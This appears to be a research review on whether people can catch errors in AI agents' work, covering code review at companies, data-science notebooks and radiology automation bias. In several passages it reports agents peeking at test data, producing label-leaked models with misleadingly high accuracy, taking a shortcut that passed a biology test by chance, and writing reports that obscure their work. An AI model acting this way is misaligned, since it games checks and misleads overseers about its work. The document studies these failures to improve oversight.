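Better agents can also explain, test and document their work better, which may offset some of these problems. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step, so that a separate audit agent can trace a claim to its evidence or rerun an analysis. Scientists who worked with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. An audit agent also found that the system had looked at test data while building a model, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and redid the work. The researchers were evaluating their own system, partly with errors they had planted, so the gain may be smaller for errors that occur naturally.

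Agents don't document their work well by default. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that two researchers who had written machine-learning papers reviewed two papers written by agents and rejected both. One reviewer found the writing so dense and hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Both reviewers could still see that the research was bad, but they were specialists in the subject.

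AI checkers also miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms, so we can't use the break-even formula to work out whether following the systems' advice would have improved the papers. Human reviewers aren't fully reliable either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors.

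*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also describes agents that reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught technical, coding and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. With such an assistant, the engineer at the online shop could spend less time looking for bugs in the 500 lines, but she would still have to notice that the code has no rule for the delivery charge.

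## Do experts catch mistakes in AI-written code, analyses and plans that novices miss?

Experts catch some mistakes that novices miss, but usually only when they know that kind of mistake and go looking for it. Years of experience predict who will catch mistakes less well than one might expect. There are few experiments on this, most of them small, and several of those on code review predate capable agents.

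### A hiring test with a piece missing

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same task with the same agent. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers counted eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on participants' ratings of their own data-science experience. The task came from a take-home test for hiring data scientists, which job candidates had several days to complete without AI. Participants had 30 minutes and used GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

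Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The data covered measures such as hours spent in meetings and on email but, as the instructions said, didn't record who had left. Participants had to invent a substitute for the missing information and make clear how little the results could then prove.

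Left to itself, the agent usually dealt with the gap by making a mistake called label leakage. Suppose Ana works 60 hours a week and Ben works 40, and nobody recorded whether either of them left. The agent assumes that people who work more than 50 hours leave, so it labels Ana a leaver. It then trains a model to predict that label from working hours. The model learns the 50-hour rule and scores 100%, but only because it is tested against the agent's own assumption. Ben may be the one who resigned. In the researchers' trials, a single prompt produced a polished notebook with a meaningless accuracy of 90% or more. A reviewer could find the problem by tracing where the label came from or by questioning why the accuracy was so high.

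### What the experts noticed

Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, which none of their builders noticed. Leakage was nearly as common among the experts (four of six) as among the novices (seven of nine). Only two participants spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were professional data scientists.

The gap was wider on questions about participants' own work, such as what had replaced the missing label and which variables the model used. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain what went into their model, compared with one of ten novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. One split the job among three subagents, didn't look at their reasoning, and ran out of time before reading the result.

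Novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average, so a manager who judged only completeness would probably have preferred their work. Two designers finished the whole task but scored zero on understanding, while one data scientist finished an eighth of it and scored 100% on understanding. Experts' notebooks scored slightly higher on validity, which included avoiding leakage and evaluating soundly (59% against 50%), but there were so few notebooks that the difference could easily be chance.

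The four participants who challenged the agent's method when reviewing its work were all experts. Some novices checked in other ways. Two asked the agents to check their own work, but neither they nor the agents caught the leakage in the completed notebooks. Two designers read much of what the agent wrote, but one said she "cannot really pick out issues", and both notebooks scored 38% on validity. The AI model that helped grade the notebooks also sometimes overlooked leakage, and the human graders had to correct it.

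Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results at the end (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), but their notebooks were not clearly more complete or valid. A reviewer's confidence may therefore reflect her attitude to AI more than the quality of the work she has approved. Trust and expertise were also correlated in this group, at about 0.5, so 20 people are too few to separate their effects reliably.

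The sample is so small that if one expert had scored 100% on understanding instead of zero, the experts' average would have risen by 12.5 percentage points. All the participants worked for one company and rated their own expertise, and half an hour is a short time for this task. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### Reviewing a plan and a notebook without AI

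The same 20 people then did two exercises without using AI. They edited an AI-written plan for studying how employees had taken up an AI assistant, then wrote a critique of a notebook on the same subject. The researchers had planted eight flaws, five in both documents and three only in the notebook.

| Planted flaw | Caught by (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Left out everyone who didn't use the assistant | 14 |
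| Measured use of the assistant in only one way | 12 |
| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| Chose a poor chart for the results | 8 |
| Treated an arbitrary cutoff for correlations as a conclusion | 5 |
| Scaled a chart so that tiny differences looked large | 3 |
| Described a data-cleaning step that the code didn't perform | 0 |
| Never stated that the analysis had found no relationship | 0 |

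Ma and colleagues don't break these results down by expertise, so we can't tell whether the experts caught more, but some flaws escaped experts and novices alike. All 20 people, including the data scientists, missed the last flaw in the table. They could have noticed it without much statistics, by comparing a number with the paragraph below it. The notebook gave correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and the paragraph explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant without mentioning that there was practically none.

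People also caught the five flaws that appeared in both documents more often in the plan (39% on average) than in the notebook (28%). Twelve people objected to leaving out the non-users when they read the plan, but only five did when they read the notebook. This suggests that an expert's time may be better spent reviewing before the agent starts work than after. However, participants saw the plan first, and some may not have bothered to make the same point twice.

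### Security flaws in code

Experiments on code review can help distinguish flaws that reviewers lack the knowledge to find from flaws they miss through inattention. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. One version allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Of its 80 reviewers, 52 caught the flaw. The other version didn't check the range of a number, so users could gain something by entering a negative one. Only 14 of its 66 reviewers caught that flaw. Both flaws come from trusting whatever users type, and neither takes deep security knowledge to find, but SQL injection has a pattern that many programmers have learned to recognise.

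The researchers then told people the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. These 13 had known enough to spot it the first time but had been looking for other things. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only seven found it. Some of the others had found an ordinary bug and assumed it was the security flaw.

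Years of professional experience did not significantly predict who caught the flaw on the first try, but two other factors did: how often people reviewed code and how much they thought about security when writing their own. A later experiment, *Less is More* (2022), gave reviewers security instructions and checklists. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) says that experiment's results suggest that instructions to look for security problems can help people find them.

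Both experiments predate capable agents, and the 2021 researchers planted their flaws by hand. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied developers who code with AI assistants. A developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical authorisation flaw, which lets people do things they shouldn't be allowed to do, that more senior participants missed. The paper attributes this to specific security knowledge and deliberate habits of checking. One developer's catch is weak evidence, but it fits the result of the larger experiment.

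Experience seems to matter more when people write the code. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a small web application and checked it for five common weaknesses. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Using Google's Gemini, free or paid, made no significant difference, so it didn't make up for a lack of experience. The study didn't test whether experienced developers are also better at finding these weaknesses in agent-written code.

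### How experienced users supervise agents

Experienced users of an agent are more likely to let it act without their approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction.

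Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That could be good oversight, but the data don't show how many mistakes users caught or let through. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. They were experienced with the tool, but not necessarily with the subject. The company adds that software is unusually easy to test, and that people may be slower to adopt this approach in fields where checking an agent's work takes the same expertise as doing it.

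Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at knowledge of the subject instead. Claude read about 400,000 sessions and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she specified exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce and noticed the case it got wrong. A session was a "verified success" if the user got what she wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above, after adjusting for the kind and value of the work. A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

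Part of the link between expertise and success in these figures may come from how Anthropic measured them. Claude judged both from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. Claude also judged success by what the user set out to do, not by whether the result was sound. If a designer was happy with a model of employee departures that had label leakage, and the code ran without errors, the session could have counted as a success.

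### What a biologist has to know

In science, an agent can reach an acceptable answer by a wrong method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. In one test, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached the answer.

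In another test, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher can quickly check the data behind the labels by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. He also has to know to exclude moments when the fly is grooming itself, because the labels mean nothing then.

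But he also watches for an error that knowledge of biology wouldn't reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible, so he has to know how the laboratory's software fits together as well as how flies walk.

A scientist who did these analyses herself would need the same knowledge but would use it differently. She would be unlikely to let one fly represent the group by accident, so she wouldn't have to check for that in her own work. When she reviews an agent's work, she has to look for shortcuts that wouldn't occur to her. She could rule out some of them by writing every step of the method into her instructions, but Passi and Singh point out that this takes so much effort that it defeats the purpose of delegating.

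People without specialist knowledge may judge an analysis by how well it is presented. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts and four non-experts, all of whom knew something about biomedical research, rated 21 AI-written analyses. The analyses were about using gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. According to the paper, non-experts tended to reward clarity and usability, while experts cared more about sample size, whether the study measured the right outcome, and overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its data. When the model Kimi K2.6 used a package of instructions and tools for medical research, the non-experts' ratings rose by 1.68 points on a seven-point scale, but the experts' ratings didn't change.

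That example rests on three analyses, and the researchers work for the company behind the package. The experts also barely agreed with each other. They scored −0.15 on the usual measure of agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is what chance would produce. Nobody checked whether the proposed genes predict anything, so we can't tell whether the experts' ratings were more accurate than the non-experts'. The study does show that the two groups can want different things from the same analysis, and that one expert's approval may be weak evidence that an analysis is good.

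### As much expertise as the task, or more?

Most of this evidence suggests that reviewing a task takes about as much domain expertise as doing it. Ma and colleagues used a test for hiring data scientists, and the two people who noticed label leakage were data scientists, one senior and one junior. The data scientist who relied on three subagents had more than ten years of experience. In the Anthropic sessions, success improved mostly between novice and intermediate users, and deep expertise added little.

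These studies neither show nor rule out that a reviewer needs to know more about the subject than someone who could do the task well. To find out, researchers would have to give the same agent's work to ordinary practitioners and leading specialists, and count the mistakes each group caught. They would also have to repeat the test with better agents, whose remaining mistakes may be subtler. Most of the experts who built a model missed label leakage, a well-known error that a working data scientist could be expected to recognise.

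Reviewers also seem to need the habit of tracing a result back to its source, some knowledge of the shortcuts that agents take, and enough time. A more senior specialist doesn't necessarily have any of these.

Many users don't have even "as much expertise as the task" requires, because agents let people take on work they couldn't do themselves. Ma and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis in which 16.8% of ChatGPT use at work involved tasks outside the user's occupation. Before agents, a company probably wouldn't have asked a designer to build a model of which employees will leave, so she didn't need to be able to check one.

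## What kind of review do companies need once AI writes most of their code?

When AI writes most of a company's code, people can't read every change closely, so the company has to decide which ones they should spend time on. At the company with the most detailed data, AI now reviews more changes than people do. Reviewers elsewhere say they pay more attention to whether a change is the right one to make and fits the design. Judging that depends more on knowing the product than the programming language.

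### What review is for

Besides looking for defects, a colleague who reviews a change learns how that part of the system works and can repair it later if the author is away. She can also question the design before anyone builds on it, and junior programmers learn from her comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes modern review as a lightweight successor to code inspection, which involved formal meetings with assigned roles. Now a reviewer usually comments on particular lines of a pull request, the author revises it, and the reviewer approves or rejects the result.

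If a reviewer at the online shop asks what happens to the delivery charge, she may prevent wrong refunds and also teach the code's author an unwritten policy. An AI reviewer might prevent them too, but the team would learn nothing if one agent raised the problem and another fixed it.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines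 to 61.

AI probably caused much of this increase, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI, and used colleagues as a comparison to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The table's figures are approximate because they combine the growth in volume with the share of pull requests that got each kind of review.

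| For every 100 pull requests before the surge | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Got a written comment from a reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests in total, but only because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The data can't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment read all of it and found nothing wrong, or barely looked at it.

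Changes that people reviewed closely began taking longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through close human review, and late in the study it began approving some automatically after an AI review.

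People seem to have reviewed AI-written changes at least as carefully as other changes. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused problems. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as human review declined. That share should have risen if less review had let through many more serious and obvious failures, so He and colleagues see the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

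But the revert rate is a share of all changes, and the number of changes is growing. If one change in 100 causes a failure, a company that merges three times as many changes will have three times as many failures. A revert also happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change. If the shop refunded slightly too much on each return, nobody might notice for months. Code that duplicates an existing function may never cause a revert, though it makes later work harder. And when an agent can write a repair in minutes, a team may repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, which would lower the revert rate without improving quality.

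The researchers also looked for repairs. Within a week of an AI-authored pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that these authors were just busier. The data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. Barnett, who followed individual pull requests in open-source projects, did find that agents' changes were followed by more fixes than people's changes were.

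A flat revert rate also doesn't show that the missing human reviews were useless. AI review expanded and the models improved over the same months, so AI may have caught defects that people used to catch, or the code may have had fewer defects to begin with. To find out, a company could randomly assign similar changes to human review, AI review or both, and count the defects that surface over the following year.

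### What reviewers say they look for now

Newman and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 people there in the summer of 2026. They asked only some respondents how review had changed since people began writing code with AI. The answers below come from 322 people, and the rest of each group gave neutral answers.

| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agree | Disagree |
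|---|---|---|
| My review focuses more on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Reviewing feels less like a chance to mentor | 62% | 19% |
| I put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Review is less useful for learning new ways to code | 50% | 28% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |

Some reviewers welcomed the shift because AI fixes small faults and frees them to think about design. Others had no choice, because authors can now try out a design by having an agent build it, so the reviewer may first see the design in the finished code. Authors also understand their own changes less well. Of the people asked how often an author couldn't explain a change, 49% said more often than before and 26% said less often.

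One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people almost always view their mail. The team realised this only after merging it. A reviewer who didn't know how people used the product could have checked every line against the bug report and still approved the fix.

Reviewers used to look less closely at changes from colleagues who usually wrote good code. One interviewee said every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get, because an experienced author may not have read what the agent wrote. A trusted colleague's change may therefore take longer to review than it used to, even if the code is just as good.

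AI helps with reviewing but doesn't seem to solve the problem of volume. In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code. Most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who said worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who said slower). Yet 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews, and only 22% found it easier. People who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy loads drive people to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI review makes it harder to keep up.

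These are self-reports from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part. "Higher-level review" could also describe two different habits. One reviewer may think hard about whether partial returns should work this way, while another skims 500 lines for their general shape because she has 12 more changes waiting. Both could truthfully agree with the first statement in the table. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

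### Does the work fall on senior staff?

Some evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that the extra reviewing falls on experienced people. He and colleagues cite research finding that AI-assisted programming left maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. In their own data, a small number of people did a very large amount of reviewing, but they don't report how senior those people were. They show that the extra code came from engineers at every level. Adopting AI raised output by 27% among the most junior group of engineers and by around 40% among senior and staff engineers, though that difference could be due to chance.

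Newman and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees because they commented on unusually many pull requests. These interviewees had a median of 14 years of professional experience, compared with 10 for survey respondents. They complained that authors ignored their comments and that the same mistakes kept recurring. The survey respondents, chosen at random from people who had commented on pull requests, said both problems had become less common. The people who review the most may therefore have a harder time than the company's averages suggest, though some of them also worked on unusually old code.

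Adding junior reviewers would spread the work, but they may not know the system well enough to catch something like the mail problem. Most of the remedies respondents favoured give reviewers better material to work with. Asked to pick the two most helpful practices besides AI review, 27% chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, 26% chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intentions, and 19% chose writing down what experienced people know about the code. If the agent and the reviewer could both read the shop's delivery policy, a less experienced reviewer could check the refund against it. But someone who knows the policy would have to write it down and keep it current, and one interviewee found that agents sometimes treat written decisions as stricter than anyone intended.

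### Does human review limit output?

If human review keeps faster coding from producing more software, companies have a strong reason to cut it. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, says one team's bottleneck there moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for such bottlenecks in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Their estimates combine the effects of autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent.

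| What they counted | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The economists explain this decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and a higher σ means that they can replace each other more easily. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25. If X is the code coming into a stage, H is the human effort there, and the two have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), then the output Y is

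Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code (X) and human effort (H) both equal 1, output (Y) is also 1. If agents double the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both code and human effort would double output, and a tool that does the reviewers' share of the work might have the same effect as doubling their effort.

But the researchers infer the human bottleneck from how gains shrink between stages and didn't measure how long changes waited for a reviewer. Much of the shrinkage happens before a colleague could review anything, since lines of code grew 17-fold and pull requests only 2.5-fold. Developers may spend time checking the agent's work before they submit it, and AI tends to use more lines than a person would. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request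 at the companies it tracks grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. Review by colleagues could explain part of the drop in gains between pull requests and releases, but so could testing, design decisions and the work of launching a product.

Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in three of four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in any of them. Faster review wouldn't help if the extra apps were poor or people didn't find them. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer advises companies to move resources towards the end of the process, including merging, releasing and maintaining software.

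The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar gap in data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Coding got faster with no apparent loss of quality, but the number of features shipped didn't rise significantly. Jellyfish, the software company that supplied the data, lists code review as one possible bottleneck, along with gathering requirements, design, testing, deployment and coordination between teams. It also suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on more thorough reviews, which would make the extra reviewing a result of faster coding rather than a bottleneck.

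Human review limits how much code a company merges only as long as the company requires it. The company that doubled its merged pull requests did so because many no longer waited for human review. The study by He and colleagues has no data on how much of the extra code was useful to customers.

### Should people read AI-written code at all?

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should replace human reviewers with agents, because agents already serve every purpose of review at least as well and at lower cost. He thinks having people review AI-written code won't work, because the queue grows as coding gets faster, until reviewers approve changes as a formality. The company would then lose much of the speed and get no real assurance about the code. Some companies have already acted on his view. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's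 instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code.

Other organisations insist on human review. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which makes a free operating system, require it for every pull request, both for security and so that a person is responsible. GitHub, which sells AI tools for writing and reviewing code, wants AI to do the routine part of review so that developers can concentrate on what needs their judgement.

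The rise in approvals without comment supports Monperrus's prediction that review will become a formality. Requiring a reviewer to approve every change won't make her read them all. If she approves a change without reading it, an automatic approval would be just as safe and would record more accurately what had been checked.

His claim that agents serve every purpose of review is harder to accept. Of the respondents Newman and colleagues asked, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 32% said the same about mistakes that came from not knowing the project's unwritten rules. Agents may improve at finding bugs, but they can't check a refund against a policy that nobody has written down. An AI reviewer may also share the author's blind spots, as all four models did with the medical-code rule in Zietsman's tests. Agents also can't learn the system for people. One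 interviewee was reluctant to automate review fully because review was the main way to keep track of what was happening in the product.

People disagree partly because they have different software in mind. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a developer working alone on a program with no users has a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The lone developer can let a bug through and fix it tomorrow, but a change to the older application may break a customer's work for reasons that only a few people remember. Newman and colleagues' interviewees said AI missed context more often in old code, which mixes outdated and current ways of doing things. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

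Most companies have both kinds of software, so one rule for all their code would probably waste reviewers' time in some places and let serious problems through in others. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and keeping track of code that people no longer look at. Meta has built a system called RADAR to automate review of low-risk changes. At the online shop, a new button colour could go through after automatic checks, while any change to refunds would go to someone who knows payments.

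Writing such a rule also takes expertise. A small correction to how the shop counts days might look harmless, but the code that checks whether a customer can still return something may rely on it. A rule based only on the number of lines changed would let the correction through, while someone who knows the system would send it to a person for review.

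## What does radiology show about who can check an AI?

Radiology experiments suggest that beginners usually gain the most from correct AI advice, while specialists are usually better at rejecting incorrect advice. But even specialists often follow bad advice, and some large studies find that experience makes little difference.

Radiology is useful here because a biopsy or a later scan usually shows whether a patient had cancer, so researchers can often find out who was right. A software company may never learn whether a reviewer should have approved a change. The people who read scans also range from students to specialists with decades of practice, and researchers can show them all the same images with the same AI.

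Most of the studies report sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom a reader identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the reader clears. A reader who copies everything a good AI suggests will have high sensitivity but catch none of the AI's errors. The readers who do best with AI overall therefore aren't necessarily the ones who notice when it is wrong.

### Who gains from an AI that is usually right

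Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists included residents, who are still training, and consultants, who are fully qualified. They first read the mammograms without AI, then read them again a month later with an AI that highlighted suspicious areas and scored the risk of cancer.

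| Readers | Cancers found without AI | Cancers found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |

The consultants' gain could be due to chance. Senior residents gained more than junior ones, so the benefit didn't shrink steadily with training. Both groups of residents found fewer cancers with AI than the consultants found without it. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

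The gap between beginners and specialists was wider in a test on collapsed lungs. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, gave 125 chest X-rays to 18 people at six levels of training. Each group's score was the chance that a reader would rate an X-ray with a collapsed lung as more suspicious than one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. With AI, radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) with less than a year's experience improved from 0.607 to 0.837, while certified radiologists improved from 0.908 to 0.933.

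The AI alone scored 0.965, so the junior radiographers would have done better still by copying it. In one X-ray, a fold of skin looked like the edge of a collapsed lung, and some of them insisted on the wrong diagnosis even with the AI's help. Their large gain shows that the AI was much better at the task than they were, not that they could oversee it. As the break-even formula would predict, people this much weaker than the AI introduce more errors into its answers than they correct. In Singapore, too, residents with AI did worse than the AI alone.

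*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review by Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), finds the same pattern for broken bones. Less experienced doctors gain the most from AI, and the gap between them and specialists narrows but doesn't close. However, the AI's skill depends on the bone. It does well on hips but has found fewer fractures than senior radiologists on X-rays of the neck and spine. A junior doctor who has learned to trust it on hips could easily trust it too much on necks, unless someone has told her where it is weak.

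### Who notices when the AI is wrong

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far radiologists follow bad advice (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

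| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the AI was right, but almost 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. If a better AI erred only 2% of the time and the radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would be right 78.5% of the time overall and the very experienced group 81.6%. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that it hardly needed the very experienced radiologists, although they would still correct more than twice as many of the AI's errors.

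The size of these falls is uncertain. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they never tested the radiologists without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without it. The AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would probably accept. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that studies like this one don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

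A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine doctors 20 brain scans to check for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. In half of the scans, the AI had flagged a normal blood vessel. The three least experienced doctors were certain that these vessels were normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. They also recommended a follow-up scan in 21 of the 30 readings with AI, up from nine without it. The three most experienced doctors were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way.

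The beginners who were most easily misled also gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI, while the experienced doctors had little room to improve. A tendency to follow the AI can help or harm the same person, depending on how often the AI is right. Knowledge wasn't the only influence on these doctors, since two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

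A few years of training may make radiologists much better at checking an AI. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy, 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. For advanced residents, who had all completed a period of training in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

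These trainees resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, probably because the test was easier. The residents read descriptions of the images, so they didn't have to spot anything themselves. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. An advanced resident only had to notice that a description of a typical cancer didn't fit a low risk estimate. Early-stage residents often followed the wrong estimates even though they trusted them less than the right ones, perhaps because they didn't know enough to act on their doubts.

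Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, add weaker evidence for the same pattern. They showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, and gave them diagnoses from an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 examinations. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (33% against 19%). But each person saw only three examinations, many on a phone, and the differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance.

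Professional readers may find it harder to notice what an AI has missed than to dismiss a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten mammogram readers. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when working without AI, and 39% when working with it. Readers also looked at these images slightly less when using AI. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, however, they correctly cleared the woman more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%).

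A flag gives the person reading the image something specific to examine and reject. If the AI flags nothing, she has to search the whole image, just as a code reviewer has to search a whole program to confirm that it has no bugs. An agent's report that all tests pass could likewise leave the engineer at the online shop with no specific place to look.

### Studies in which experience made little difference

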